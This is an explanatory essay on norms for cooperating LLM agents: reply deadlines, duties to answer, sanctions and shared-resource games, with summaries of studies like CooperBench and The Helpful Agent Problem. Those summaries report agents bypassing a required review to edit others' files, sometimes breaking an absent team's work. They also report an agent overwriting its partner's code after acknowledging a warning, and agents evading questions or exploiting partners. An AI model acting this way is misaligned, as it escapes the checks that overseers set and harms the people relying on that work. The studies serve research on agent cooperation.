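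Under such a scheme, the monitor would note at step 5 that B had missed the deadline but would not give it a sanction point. If B answered at step 7 and A had not complained, B would get no point. If A complained at step 6, B would get the point. A liveline would be useful if A asked B to report the test results after tonight's build, since a report sent before the build would be out of date.

This scheme leaves the decision to A, which knows better than the monitor whether a late answer is still useful. But A may never complain, perhaps because it needs B's help with something else, and then B never breaks the norm, however long it stays silent. A final date, after which a missed deadline counts as a breach without a complaint, would prevent this. The scheme also needs a shared log with reliable times, because a complaint and a late answer may cross in transit.

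### How long to allow

An invented example shows the effect of lengthening a deadline. Suppose 20 per cent of requests never get an answer. The other 80 per cent go to willing agents, of which 60 per cent reply at step 1, 30 per cent at step 3 and 10 per cent at step 8. The asker waits until the reply arrives or the deadline passes, then moves on to something else.

With a deadline of 5 steps, the slowest 10 per cent of willing agents are late. The asker gives up on them after 5 steps, so its average wait for a willing agent is

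0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 3 + 0.1 × 5 = 2 steps

For a request that never gets an answer, the asker waits the full 5 steps. The average over all requests is therefore 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 5 = 2.6 steps. The same calculation for three deadlines gives:

| Deadline | Willing agents that miss it | Average wait for a willing agent | Average wait over all requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 steps | 40% | 1.4 steps | 0.8 × 1.4 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.52 steps |
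| 5 steps | 10% | 2 steps | 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 5 = 2.6 steps |
| 8 steps | 0% | 2.3 steps | 0.8 × 2.3 + 0.2 × 8 = 3.44 steps |

The right choice depends mainly on how much worse it is to lose an answer than to wait another step. In 100 requests, 32 willing agents miss a deadline of 2 steps and 8 miss a deadline of 5. Moving from 2 steps to 5 saves 24 answers and adds 108 steps of waiting, or 4.5 steps per answer saved. Moving from 5 to 8 saves the last 8 answers and adds 84 steps, or 10.5 per answer. If a late answer loses the asker the equivalent of 3 steps of work, the best of the three deadlines is 2 steps. If it loses the asker 7, the best is 5, and if it loses the asker 20, the best is 8.

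The best deadline also depends on how many requests are never answered, because the asker waits out the whole deadline for each one. If half of all requests went unanswered, moving from 5 steps to 8 would add 33 steps of waiting for each answer saved, instead of 10.5. Deadlines should therefore be shorter where many requests go unanswered. If the asker has other work to do in the meantime, waiting does little harm and the deadline can be longer.

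A short deadline also gives sanction points to many agents that were willing to answer. With a deadline of 2 steps, agents miss 52 deadlines in 100 requests, and willing agents account for 32 of those misses. With 5 steps, agents miss 28 deadlines, and willing agents account for 8. Sanctioning willing agents weakens deterrence, because an agent that gets a point 40 per cent of the time even when it tries to answer has less reason to try.

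With these figures, a deadline of 3 steps would be better than one of 5. The same 10 per cent of willing agents would miss it, and the average wait would fall to 2.04 steps, since nobody replies at step 4 or 5. Real reply times are more spread out, so a team that saw many replies around step 3 would want a slightly later deadline. The best deadline is shortly after a large group of replies. To find that point, the team has to measure how long honest answers take.

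The calculation assumes that agents reply at the same speed whatever the deadline. But a short deadline may make slow agents hurry, or send a careless answer to avoid the penalty point.

### Clock time, steps or events

A deadline of five steps is ambiguous until the team decides whose steps count. If only B's own steps count and B crashes before taking all five, it never reaches the deadline, so the norm again becomes impossible to break. Hindriks and van Riemsdijk exclude such cases by requiring that time eventually passes every point. A shared counter that keeps running whatever B does has the same effect.

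Counting an agent's own steps gives a slow agent as many chances to act as a fast one. But one step of a language-model agent might take two seconds, or 20 minutes if it includes a long test run, so A can't predict when the deadline will come.

Clock time is easier to plan around, and people can understand it without knowing how the agents work. It is harder on agents that run on slow hardware or have to queue for a model. It also requires synchronized clocks, which Lopes Cardoso assumes all agents have. Network delays matter too. If a message takes one step each way, the replies from the example reach the asker at steps 3, 5 and 10. Every willing agent then misses a deadline of 2 steps, and the slowest tenth now miss even a deadline of 8. The norm should therefore specify whether B has to send its answer by the deadline or A has to receive it by then.

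A deadline set by an event can fit the purpose of an obligation better than any fixed time limit. For example, a seller who must hand over a receipt before the buyer leaves the store has as long as the receipt is useful. But the event may never happen, or may happen before the agent has had a chance to act. One party may also control the event. If B must act before the release and A decides when to release, A can put B in breach by releasing early.

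The team must also define when the time starts and what has to happen before it runs out. Shams and colleagues count time units from the end of the action that triggers the norm. If A needs three messages to explain its question, B's time would start after the last one. Their norms can require an agent either to start an action before the deadline or to start and finish it. If B only has to start, it can meet the deadline by opening the relevant file at step 4 and then doing nothing, which does not help A.

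### Grace periods, reminders and graded penalties

A single deadline sets both when A stops waiting and when the monitor gives B a point. A grace period can separate these two times. Suppose that after 2 steps A is free to look for the answer elsewhere, but B gets a point only if it has not answered after 8. With the invented figures, A waits 1.52 steps on average and no willing agent gets a point. But 32 answers in every 100 requests arrive after A has moved on, so B may do work that nobody needs. If A keeps waiting during the grace period, the scheme is the same as a single deadline of 8 steps.

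A reminder at step 2 would go out for 52 of the 100 requests. It would help if B had overlooked the question, but if B was busy, reading it would only take up more of B's time. The norm also has to specify whether a reminder resets the deadline. Hindriks and van Riemsdijk give two examples. If an alarm requires people to leave a building within 10 minutes, the 10 minutes don't keep restarting while it rings. But if somebody announces over a loudspeaker that everyone must leave within 10 minutes, and repeats this 2 minutes later, the deadline arguably moves 2 minutes later.

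The solution lets the designer specify which norms *block* later ones and which norms *cancel* earlier ones. The norm about the alarm blocks itself, so the original deadline stands. The norm about the announcement cancels itself, so the latest deadline replaces the earlier ones. For Norm 1, a reminder should normally leave the deadline unchanged. If reminders reset the deadline and B had five steps, a reminder from A at step 4 would give B until step 9, so A would do better not to send it. If A corrects its question, however, B should get a new deadline, because it may have to start again.

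Graded penalties give an agent that is already late a reason to answer. With a single deadline, B gains nothing by answering after it, and an N-2APL agent would drop the question. Suppose instead that B gets a quarter of a penalty point if it has not answered after 2 steps, another quarter after 5 and another half after 8. At step 6, B can still avoid the last half point by answering. On average, a willing agent from the example would get 0.3 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.125 points per request, compared with 0.4 if it received a full point for missing a deadline of 2 steps. An agent that never answers gets a full point either way. The risk is that agents may choose to accept the quarter point and answer later, which is acceptable only if the delay harms A by no more than a quarter point.

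### An experiment on delay and cooperation

How quickly a response follows an action can also affect whether agents cooperate. *Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays* (Nishimoto, Asatani and Sakata, February 2026) studied this with a continuous 60-second prisoner's dilemma in which two language-model agents each decided every second whether to cooperate or defect. Each agent earned 3 points for mutual cooperation and 1 point for mutual defection, while an agent that defected against a cooperator earned 5.

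Each decision took effect, and became visible to the other agent, only after a fixed delay. The researchers varied this delay from 0 to 20 seconds and kept it the same for both agents. The agents knew about the delay, and their only instruction was to maximise their own reward. Nothing in the instructions suggested using the delay against the other agent. Both had the same personality description, which described them as highly agreeable and neurotic but not conscientious. The researchers ran ten trials per condition, with GPT-5-mini and with Claude Sonnet 4, and measured cooperation over the last 20 seconds.

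With both models, mutual cooperation was highest without a delay, fell substantially at delays of 5 and 10 seconds, and partly recovered at 15 and 20 seconds. Mutual defection hardly changed. The changes in cooperation came from exploitation, in which one agent defects while the other cooperates. Exploitation was most common at the medium delays.

Nishimoto and colleagues attribute the curve to two opposing effects. A delay postpones retaliation, which makes defecting more tempting. In one trial with a 5-second delay, an agent observed that its partner "didn't retaliate against my defection", took this for patience and defected again. But the agents mostly copied each other's moves and soon returned to cooperation, so one defection tended to set off a chain of exploitation and counter-exploitation. A long delay slows this chain, so fewer rounds of it fit into the game.

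The researchers checked the explanation with a simple model that used no language model. Each agent copied its partner's last visible move with a probability of 80 or 90 per cent, and otherwise defected with a probability that rose in proportion to the delay. Averaged over 500 trials per point, the model produced much the same curves. The two effects can therefore produce a U-shape, but the researchers had to choose suitable values, so the result does not show that these effects occurred in the language-model agents.

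The recovery at long delays may partly reflect the length of the game. With a delay of 20 seconds, a defection chosen at the start takes effect at second 20, the partner's retaliation takes effect at second 40, and a response to that would arrive only as the game ends. A longer game would leave room for more retaliation. The agents also saw only the last 15 seconds of history. At this delay, an agent's switch to defection would have dropped out of its history by the time the retaliation appeared, so it might not have connected the two.

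The experiment bears on deadlines only indirectly, because it contained no obligations, deadlines or outside sanctions. A long deadline resembles a communication delay in that B can ignore a question for longer before facing any consequence. But B can answer well before a deadline, whereas the agents in the experiment could not make their moves arrive sooner. A defector also kept earning throughout the delay, while B saves the work of answering a question only once. The U-shaped curve is therefore no reason to avoid deadlines of medium length.

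The experiment is more relevant to how A should react when messages travel slowly. Nishimoto and colleagues cite a proof by Fudenberg and colleagues that players who observe each other's moves late can still sustain cooperation if they wait long enough before responding. If A stops answering B's questions before a slow reply from B could have arrived, A may start a cycle of retaliation against a partner that had already answered.

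## Requests that go unanswered

With a deadline, A knows when to stop waiting for B, but not why B stayed silent or what to do next. Norm 1 is also stricter than A needs, because only an answer satisfies it. If B had written "I don't know" at step 1, A could have looked elsewhere at once.

### Three duties

A request can create duties to acknowledge it, to accept or refuse it, and to do what it asks. Suppose A asks B to write a test for the date parser. B acknowledges the request by writing "got it", accepts it by writing "I'll do it by step 20", and carries it out by delivering the test. An agent can acknowledge a request without accepting or refusing it, or accept it without carrying it out.

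Traum and Allen, in *Discourse Obligations in Dialogue Processing*, built these distinctions into TRAINS, a program that discusses rail freight plans with a person. Its rules include these:

| Event | Resulting duty |
|---|---|
| One party requests an action | The other party must accept or reject the request and say which |
| A party accepts a request or makes a promise | That party must carry out the action |
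| One party asks a question | The other party must answer it |

B may therefore refuse to write the test but may not ignore the request, and it owes A the test only after accepting. An agent that can't answer a question can meet its duty by saying so. An agent that doesn't want to share the answer still owes a response. Acknowledging a message is a weaker duty. TRAINS attends to it only after dealing with the duties in the table and saying whatever else it intended to say.

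Many earlier theories treated answering a question as cooperation, in which the listener recognises the speaker's goal and adopts it. Traum and Allen objected that people usually respond to a stranger who asks the time, even though they may not care whether the stranger finds out. A rule that people should respond to questions explains this more simply. The rule also suits agents with different owners, because B can be obliged to respond to A without caring about A's half of the program.

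### What silence can mean

According to Allwood (1994), in *Obligations and Options in Dialogue*, communication depends on whether the listener is willing and able to continue the exchange, perceive the message, understand it and react to it. If any of these fails, the sender may hear nothing, and the best next move depends on which one it was:

| Why A hears nothing | What A should do |
|---|---|
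| The message got lost | Send it again |
| B has crashed, or has finished and shut down | Ask somebody else |
| B read the message but did not see a question in it | Ask more directly |
| B has too much other work | Wait, or ask fewer questions |
| B does not want to answer | Ask somebody else |

A reminder helps in some of these cases, does nothing in others, and makes matters worse if B is overloaded. Allwood argues that where people expect a response, "no response" is also a response, and that refusing to communicate suggests unwillingness to continue. Two people in the same room can often safely draw that conclusion, but A must first rule out both a lost message and a crash.

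Agent protocols have long included time limits for replies. The 2002 message standard of the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents has an optional "reply-by" field for the latest time at which the sender would like a reply, but the field attaches no consequence to silence. In commitment-based approaches, a request proposes a commitment that binds the receiver only if the receiver accepts it. A designer can add a timeout after which the proposal lapses.

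Under a timeout of this kind, silence counts as a refusal, whereas Traum and Allen treat it as breaking a rule. The two views are compatible if the team separates the duty to respond from the duty to do what was asked. When the time runs out, the request to write the test can lapse while B's failure to respond stays on record.

### The duty to explain a failure

A record that a request went unanswered does not show why. The monitor could ask B, but B would then need a further duty to give an account on demand. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) examines what software agents would need to take part in such exchanges. It divides them into three phases, following research on public administration. The agent first reports what it did, then answers questions and defends its conduct, and finally receives a judgement, which may include a sanction or another remedy.

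In a fictional example, robots bring relief after an earthquake. A supply robot arrives hours late, and the human operator asks why. The robot explains that it took a detour to let a rescue robot pass and then met an obstacle that was not on its map. The operator asks why it did not request a new aerial survey. The robot replies that a norm allowed such requests only when the map was at least a day old, and its map was two hours old. The operator lowers the limit to one hour and punishes nobody. A sanction would not have addressed the cause of the delay, because the robot had followed its norms.

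The operator also postpones the mapping drones' maintenance so that they can fly more often, and several stop working a few days later. The operator's supervisor then demands an account. An explanation can therefore lead to a bad remedy, and whoever chooses the remedy may have to explain it too.

Baldoni and colleagues, whose work Cranefield and Oren review, express this duty as an accountability agreement that a programmer can write down. The agreement records who must give the account, who may ask for it and under what condition, what form it takes and which task it concerns. They also hold that an agent is accountable only for goals it has explicitly accepted. Under that principle, if B never responded to the request for a test, A can demand an explanation for the silence but not for the missing test.

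A demand that B explain itself is also a request, so B can ignore it too. The monitor has to be able to decide without B's help, for example by letting the sanction point stand unless B explains itself in time.

### CooperBench: two coding agents and a message channel

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, January 2026) tests teams much like A and B. Each of its 652 tasks gives two agents different features to add to the same open-source program. The features are compatible, but they affect overlapping code. The agents work on separate copies and can't see each other's changes, but they can message each other at any time. Each agent may take up to 100 actions. The researchers then merge the two sets of changes, and the pair succeeds only if the result passes the tests for both features.

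The researchers compared pairs of agents with a single agent that built both features. They also had a language model search the pairs' conversations for questions that got no reply, an irrelevant reply or a vague one:

| Model | Tasks solved by one agent | Tasks solved by a pair | Conversations with an unanswered or evaded question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% | 5.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% | 9.9% |
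| MiniMax-M2 | 36% | 14% | 21.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 22% | 13% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-30B | 6% | 5% | 1.9% |

The leading models thus solved only about a quarter of the tasks in pairs. MiniMax-M2 evaded the most questions and lost the most from working in a pair, though with only five models this may be a coincidence. The zero for Qwen3-Coder isn't evidence that it answers questions, because its conversations averaged about one message. The figures in the last column are probably too low, because the judge could report only one problem per conversation and had instructions to report none unless it could quote strong evidence.

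The message channel did not significantly improve success. GPT-5 pairs solved 27.9 per cent of the tasks both with and without it, and Claude pairs solved 25.9 per cent with it and 27.3 per cent without. Messages reduced edit conflicts, but the researchers' software could repair many of them anyway. Some agents used as much as a fifth of their steps on communication.

One pair of agents that failed had exchanged ten messages, totaling more than 3,000 words, about adding two options to the same function. They answered each other, but wrote almost entirely about which lines each would edit. One agent then reported the wrong default value for the other's option, and neither noticed.

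To find out why pairs failed, the researchers read 50 failed runs by hand and assigned each a main cause:

- **Expectation, 42 per cent.** One agent clearly announced its plans, and the other worked as if it had not.
- **Commitment, 32 per cent.** An agent did not do what it had promised, or promised something its partner could not check.
- **Communication, 26 per cent.** The agents did not properly exchange questions, intentions or news. In one run, an agent asked "Which approach would you prefer?" and never got a reply.

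Unanswered questions are only part of the communication category. In a separate count of the visible symptoms in all failed runs, they made up 8.7 per cent, compared with 33.2 per cent for duplicated work. A duty to answer would therefore not prevent most of these failures. It might even produce more exchanges like one that Stanford's institute for human-centred AI describes in *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork*, its article about the study. An agent acknowledged its partner's warning, then overwrote the partner's code anyway.

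In some successful pairs, one agent made its request easy to answer by describing two complete ways to divide the work and asking its partner to pick one by number.

### Later results with newer models

CooperBench scores have risen a great deal since then. In September 2026, Du, Zhang and colleagues reported in *Relic* that their system solved 371 of 469 tasks, or 79.1 per cent, compared with 59.1 per cent for an earlier system of two equal partners. They excluded 183 tasks they found to be broken, so these figures are not strictly comparable with the original ones.

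Even with newer models, agents did worse in ordinary pairs than alone. On 47 tasks for which every system used Claude Opus 4.6, a single agent solved 26, an ordinary pair 13, and a pair using Relic 28. Relic's two-task lead over the single agent could easily be chance, but its improvement over the ordinary pair is large.

Relic lets agents turn repeated problems into rules. If changes to shared code keep breaking a partner's work, an agent can propose a rule that someone must review such changes. Once the team approves the rule, the software raises the priority of the review, assigns it to a role and, if the rule requires it, holds back unreviewed work. A replacement agent inherits the duty with the role, even if it knows nothing of the earlier problems.

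In a separate experiment, Du and colleagues gave new teams a set of rules that earlier teams had developed. The teams' programs behaved correctly in 25.4 per cent of the tests without the rules, 34.6 per cent with the rules as text and 41.2 per cent when the software also applied them. This is a reason to build a duty to answer into the message system as well as write it in the prompt. But most of the rules that came into regular use in Relic's main study concerned reviews, releases and test evidence, so the results don't show what a rule about questions would add.

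### When agents help without being asked

A stronger norm might require agents to do whatever their partners ask. Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026) give reasons against this in *The Helpful Agent Problem*. In their experiments, an agent called Alice needs a change to a file that belongs to another agent, Bob. Alice is supposed to send such requests to a reviewer, who approves only changes that harm nobody else, but the reviewer becomes unavailable. Bob has permission to edit the file and could make the change as a favour to Alice, but this would bypass the review.

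Nobody told Bob to help, and Bob gained nothing by helping. Across four recent models, owners still made the change in 46.9 per cent of the tasks in the researchers' own benchmark. They approved the change without making it in 19.4 per cent, refused in 1.4 per cent, and did none of these things in the remaining 32.3 per cent. Not all of that last group ignored a question, because Alice asked the owner directly in fewer than half of the tasks. Still, owners that did not help rarely said so, which left Alice unable to tell whether help was coming.

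Some tasks were designed so that the obvious change would break an absent team's work. On those tasks, 43.7 per cent of the favours caused such harm, although a safe alternative always existed. Claude Sonnet 5.5 caused almost none, while three-quarters of Gemini 3.7 Flash's favours caused harm with one set of practice tasks.

Choudhury and colleagues then tested how instructions changed the behaviour of one model, GPT-6 Luna:

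| Condition | Tasks with a favour |
|---|---|
| No extra instruction | 86% |
| "Send requests only to the reviewer" | 61% |
| "Edit only what your own task requires" | 0% |
| Four turns per task for the owner instead of 15 | 0% |
| Four turns, with an instruction to help where possible | 87% |

The quoted instructions are paraphrases. When agents could send requests only to the reviewer, Alice stopped asking Bob, but Bob read the requests in the shared channel and volunteered. The rule limiting agents to edits on their own tasks ended the favours completely, but it also meant Alice finished none of its tasks while the reviewer was away.

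The last two rows matter most for Norm 1. With little time, owners did their own work and ignored their neighbour's. Adding one sentence to the prompt brought the favours back under the same time limit. So a plain instruction can overcome a busy agent's tendency to neglect others, at least in a model that, unlike the colluding firms, loses no profit by obeying.

For A and B, the results suggest requiring agents to respond to requests but not to comply with them. Bob would then have to tell Alice "I can't change this without a review", but he would not have to edit anything.

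### A duty to answer

A revised Norm 1 could read as follows:

- **The question.** The asker marks the message as a question, addresses it to one agent, and states when it needs the answer and what it will do if none comes.
- **The receipt.** The message system confirms automatically when the question enters the other agent's prompt. Acknowledging a question thus costs the agent nothing.
- **The response.** Within a set number of steps after the receipt, the agent must answer, refuse with a reason, or promise an answer by a particular step.
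- **The promise.** An agent that promises an answer must deliver it by that step, or say by then that it can't.
- **The account.** An agent that misses either deadline gets a sanction point, which the monitor removes if the agent shows that it could not have responded, for example because it had crashed.

In the notation of NPL(s), the central part looks like this:

```
settled(Agent,Q)   :- answered(Agent,Q) .
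settled(Agent,Q)   :- refused(Agent,Q,Reason) .
responded(Agent,Q) :- settled(Agent,Q) .
responded(Agent,Q) :- promised(Agent,Q,Step) & needed_by(Q,N) & Step <= N .

norm n1a: received(Agent,Q)
   -> obligation(Agent, not withdrawn(Q), responded(Agent,Q), overdue(Q))
      if unfulfilled: point(Agent,Q) .

norm n1b: promised(Agent,Q,Step)
   -> obligation(Agent, not withdrawn(Q), settled(Agent,Q), past(Step))
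      if unfulfilled: point(Agent,Q) .
```

Here `overdue(Q)` counts from receipt, and `past(Step)` becomes true once the promised step is over. A promise counts as a response only if it falls within the time A has stated. B can't put off its answer with repeated promises, because each promise creates its own obligation, which later promises do not cancel.

A still needs something to do when the norm fails:

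1. If no receipt arrives, A's software sends the question once more. If that brings no receipt either, A treats B as unavailable, and B gets no point.
2. If there is a receipt but no response, the software sends one reminder shortly before the deadline, which stays where it was.
3. If B refuses or the deadline passes, A follows the default it announced, provided it can undo the result.
4. If A can't undo the result, it asks another agent or a person, and withdraws the question so that B does not work on it for nothing.

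Suppose A writes at step 0: "Does your function still accept empty dates? I need to know by step 12. Otherwise I'll go on handling them." B receives this at step 1 and has five steps to respond. At step 4 it writes that it is running tests and will answer by step 10. If it does, it fulfills both obligations. If B had said nothing, A would have carried on at step 7 with code that handles empty dates, which does no harm if empty dates never occur.

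A can also use the default to decide how long to wait for an answer. If A's guess is wrong one time in five and takes 10 steps to correct, guessing adds 2 steps on average. A should wait no more than about 2 steps for B, unless it has other work in the meantime.

A default must never replace permission. "If I don't hear from you, I'll edit your file" would let A escape Norm 2 whenever B was busy. Asking another helper can't replace permission either. When the reviewer was away, Alice got its changes from Bob, and this sometimes harmed an absent team. A may take a question to somebody else, but a request for approval has to wait for an agent or person with the authority to approve it.

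### Empty replies, floods and late answers

**Empty replies.** Under the norm, "ok" and "I'll look into it" don't count as replies, since neither is an answer, a refusal or a promise with a date. Answers that are irrelevant or too vague to use are harder to rule out. A language model can judge the reply, as in CooperBench, or A can mark the question as still open and, if B objects, the monitor decides. The norm could also describe a good answer. *Gricean Norms as a Basis for Effective Collaboration* (Saad, Murukannaiah and Singh, 2025) does something similar for a GPT-4-based assistant that fetches keys for a person in a puzzle game.

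The assistant's norms come from the philosopher Paul Grice's principles of conversation, which call for speakers to be sufficiently informative, truthful, relevant and clear. The assistant checked each instruction against these norms and either filled in what was missing or asked a precise question. If somebody requested a green key and there was none, it offered the yellow or the red one. Over 55 instructions, the assistant acted correctly 95 per cent of the time with the norms and 75 per cent without them, and its responses with the norms were little more than half as long. One author graded the responses, and the version with norms also saw worked examples that named the relevant norm, so the norms may not explain all of the improvement.

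Refusals are a bigger loophole. Saying "I can't help with that" takes B almost no effort, so B could obey the new norm by refusing every question. Both agents would still be in the prisoner's dilemma they started with, except that A would no longer wait for a reply that never comes. The team therefore has to limit the reasons for refusing, for instance to not knowing the answer, not being allowed to share it, or needing more than a certain number of steps to find it. The monitor can check some of these reasons against B's log, and A can see from the record if B refuses far more often than A does.

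TRAINS deals with its obligations before its own plans, and usually takes the latest obligation first. This works with one person who waits for replies. But if A sent B a question at every step and B were built this way, B would never do its own work, and the oldest questions would go unanswered. A competitor could also flood B with requests to make it collect sanction points.

A limit on questions over time is better than allowing each agent only two open questions at once. The latter would not solve the problem, because A could ask another question as soon as B answered one, and the faster B replied, the more work it would get. If only the first four questions in every 20 steps create a duty to answer, and each answer takes one step, B never has to spend more than a fifth of its time answering them. A may still send a fifth question, but B can ignore it without a breach. Because A has to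 choose its questions, it may also look up the easy answers itself.

Suppose B answers late, at step 9, after A has followed its default. If the default was right, the answer is useless and B should not have sent it. If the default was wrong, A still needs to know. The team can add a contrary-to-duty obligation that applies once A reports that it has followed its default. B must then tell A if that was a mistake, and otherwise need not reply. For the same reason, an agent should settle its open questions before it shuts down. The instructions in CooperBench required each agent to send a final summary of its work before stopping, but did not require it to answer its partner's questions first.

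### Has anyone tested such a norm?

None of these experiments directly tested a duty to answer. To test it, a researcher would have to compare the same agents with and without the duty and count how many questions they answered in each case.

The nearest evidence comes from parts of three studies. Khatua and colleagues report that agents frequently ignored optional wording and complied more often once their instructions made the final summary mandatory. The researchers give no figures for this and say that better instructions improved results only marginally. Choudhury and colleagues showed that an instruction to help can change what a busy agent does, but they counted favours, not replies. Saad and colleagues tested how well an agent responds to unclear instructions, but their assistant always responded.

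CooperBench could be used to test this directly. Pairs of agents could work under four conditions: the existing instructions, the duty to answer stated as text, the duty with sanction points, and a message system that stops an agent from finishing while it has open questions. The effect on success would probably be modest. GPT-5 pairs failed 72 per cent of their tasks. If unanswered questions caused 8.7 per cent of those failures, as the symptom counts suggest, eliminating them would raise success from 28 to about 34 per cent. Eliminating all communication failures, which made up 26 per cent of failures, would raise it to about 47 per cent, close to what GPT-5 achieved alone. Newer models fail less often and perhaps for different reasons, so a researcher would first have to count how many questions they still leave unanswered.

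## Whether sanctions sustain cooperation over shared resources

When B ignores a question from A, A knows which agent is responsible and can ignore B's questions in return. This is harder in a larger group that shares something, such as a computing budget or a set of tests that somebody has to maintain. If one agent neglects the tests, it harms all the others a little, and an agent that responds by neglecting them too also harms those that did their part. Economists study this problem with public goods games, in which agents decide how much to put into a common pot, and commons games, in which they decide how much to take out of one.

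### Paying in and taking out

In a public goods game, each of N agents receives e tokens and contributes some of them, c, to the pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by α, which is more than 1 but less than N, and divides it equally. Agent i ends up with

π_i = e − c_i + α(c_1 + … + c_N)/N

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave seven agents 20 tokens each, multiplied whatever they contributed to a shared pot by 1.6, and split the result equally. If all seven contribute everything, each gets 1.6 × 20 = 32 tokens. If one keeps its 20 tokens while the other six contribute theirs, the pot grows to 192 and each share is 27.4, which leaves the free-rider with 47.4 tokens and the others with 27.4. A contributed token returns 1.6/7 = 0.23 to the agent that gave it, so a self-interested agent contributes nothing, whatever the others do. If all seven reason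 this way, each ends up with 20 tokens instead of 32.

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) uses a commons game in which five agents fish a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. The fish left at the end of each month double, up to that limit, so each agent can catch 10 tons a month without depleting the lake. Suppose one agent catches 20 tons while the others catch 10 each. The remaining 40 tons double to 80, and the group can catch only 30 tons the next month, instead of 50, if the lake is to refill. If all five share this cut equally, each loses 4 tons. Over the two months, the overfisher gains 6 tons, each of the others loses 4, and the group loses 10.

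A selfish agent may still hold back if it expects the others to do the same. If all five catch 20 tons at once, they empty the lake in a month and have 20 tons each, compared with 120 each for a year of restraint. This reason disappears in a one-shot game. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026) describes one in which ten agents can each take up to 10 units from a pool of 100, and whatever is left is tripled and shared equally. Each unit taken gives the taker 1 but reduces every agent's share, including the taker's, by 0.3. Self-interested agents therefore take everything and end up with 10 units each, when taking nothing would have given them 30 each.

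### Who pays for the punishment

Sanctions can remove the gain from free-riding, but an agent has to impose them. In Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' game, an agent can pay one token to take three from another. The free-rider gained 15.4 tokens, so spending six tokens to take 18 from it would more than cancel the gain. If one contributor spends all six and the free-rider contributes fully from then on, each of the other agents earns another 4.6 tokens per round. The punisher recovers its costs after two rounds, but the other five agents receive the same increase without spending anything. Each agent would therefore prefer that another punish, and in the last round a self-interested agent would not punish. Researchers call this the second-order problem because punishment is itself a public good.

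In 1986 the political scientist Robert Axelrod proposed a solution, the *metanorm*, under which agents punish both those who break a norm and those who fail to punish them. An agent that saves a token by not punishing then risks losing three for every token another agent spends punishing it. But punishing non-punishers also uses resources, so a 1992 model by Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson included "moralists", which punish defectors, agents that fail to punish defectors, and agents that fail to punish those non-punishers.

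The metanorm is stable only if enough agents are willing to punish. *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues, 2025) reports that both Axelrod and Boyd and Richerson found that norm violators take over if a population does not keep enough punishers. Mahmoud and colleagues later linked the collapse of norms to weak enforcement and free-riding. A single moralist among seven agents that never punish would have to punish all seven and lose payoff each time. The metanorm can also weaken while everybody complies, because agents that would never punish then earn as much as those that would, and the difference shows only at the next breach. The metanorm does not favour good norms either, since punishment can sustain cooperation "or anything else", as the title of Boyd and Richerson's paper notes.

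A designer can avoid the second-order problem by having a program impose the penalties, as in the market experiment with colluding firms. Language models seem to prefer this solution too. In *Internal vs. External* (2026), agents in 30 runs discussed which rules to adopt and never proposed that agents pay to punish one another. They left every penalty to an overseer or the simulation software. Another option is to give one agent, the leader, a budget for fines, as in *When Transparency Backfires* (2026). But nobody can fine the leader, so the rules do nothing to stop it from free-riding.

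### Sharing a lake

GovSim, a 2024 simulation by Piatti and colleagues, tested what language models do without formal sanctions. In one scenario, five copies of a model fished a shared lake for up to 12 months. Each month they chose their catches in private, saw what everyone had caught and then talked. Two other scenarios, about sheep on a pasture and pollution in a river, used the same arithmetic. Each of the 15 models had five runs per scenario. GPT-4o did best, keeping the resource going for the whole year in 53.3 per cent of its runs, followed by Claude 3 Opus at 46.7 per cent and GPT-4 Turbo at 40 per cent. Most of the other models never succeeded, and several used up the resource in the first month of every run.

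Many of these failures were probably errors of reasoning, which sanctions would not have corrected. When a model had to choose a catch without a group, it chose a sustainable amount at most 30 per cent of the time. Survival increased by four months on average when agents were told how much they could take in total without shrinking the stock. Agents also overused the resource by 22 per cent more when they couldn't communicate.

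Talk was less effective against a selfish agent. When a newcomer instructed to maximise its own profit joined four GPT-4o agents that had already fished together for three months, the survival rate fell from 53.3 to 33.3 per cent. In some runs the others persuaded the newcomer to catch less, but they could not force it to.

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026), eight newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, fished a similar lake, but each agent now needed seven units of fish per round to stay in the game. After fishing, agents could propose laws, written as short programs, that set catch limits, imposed penalties, moved fish between accounts or expelled a member. If a majority approved a law, the software applied it in every later round.

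When the lake could feed all five agents, the power to make laws raised the share of groups that lasted 12 rounds without anyone starving from 52.5 to 75 per cent, with 40 runs in each condition. The difference is not statistically significant after correction for the study's six comparisons. When the lake shrank until it could no longer feed everyone, laws made almost no difference, with a success rate of 2.5 per cent compared with zero. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of penalties, because nearly half of all proposals were catch limits, and agreeing on a limit may have helped as much as the threat of punishment.

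The agents were reluctant to expel members, the harshest measure. They often proposed laws that would do so, mainly to save fish, but passed only 1.6 per cent of those whose preview named the agents to be expelled. In a separate test, Rehm asked models to vote on different versions of one expulsion law. They approved it 8 per cent of the time when the preview named an agent to be expelled and 55 per cent when the expulsion would happen only later. Agents may find it easier to agree on penalties in advance than to impose them on a particular member.

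### Choosing whether to have sanctions

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had seven copies of a model play the public goods game for 15 rounds. In each round, every agent chose to join either a sanctioning institution or a sanction-free one, then played only with the other members. Members of the sanctioning institution received another 20 tokens, which they could keep or spend on punishing or rewarding each other. Each token spent on punishment took three tokens from the target, and each token spent on reward gave the target one. Agents could not talk, and their names changed every round, so none could build a reputation.

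| Model | Mean contribution (out of 20) | Chose the sanctioning institution | Contributed 5 tokens or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 58.9% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 70.5% | 29.5% |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 100% | 0% |
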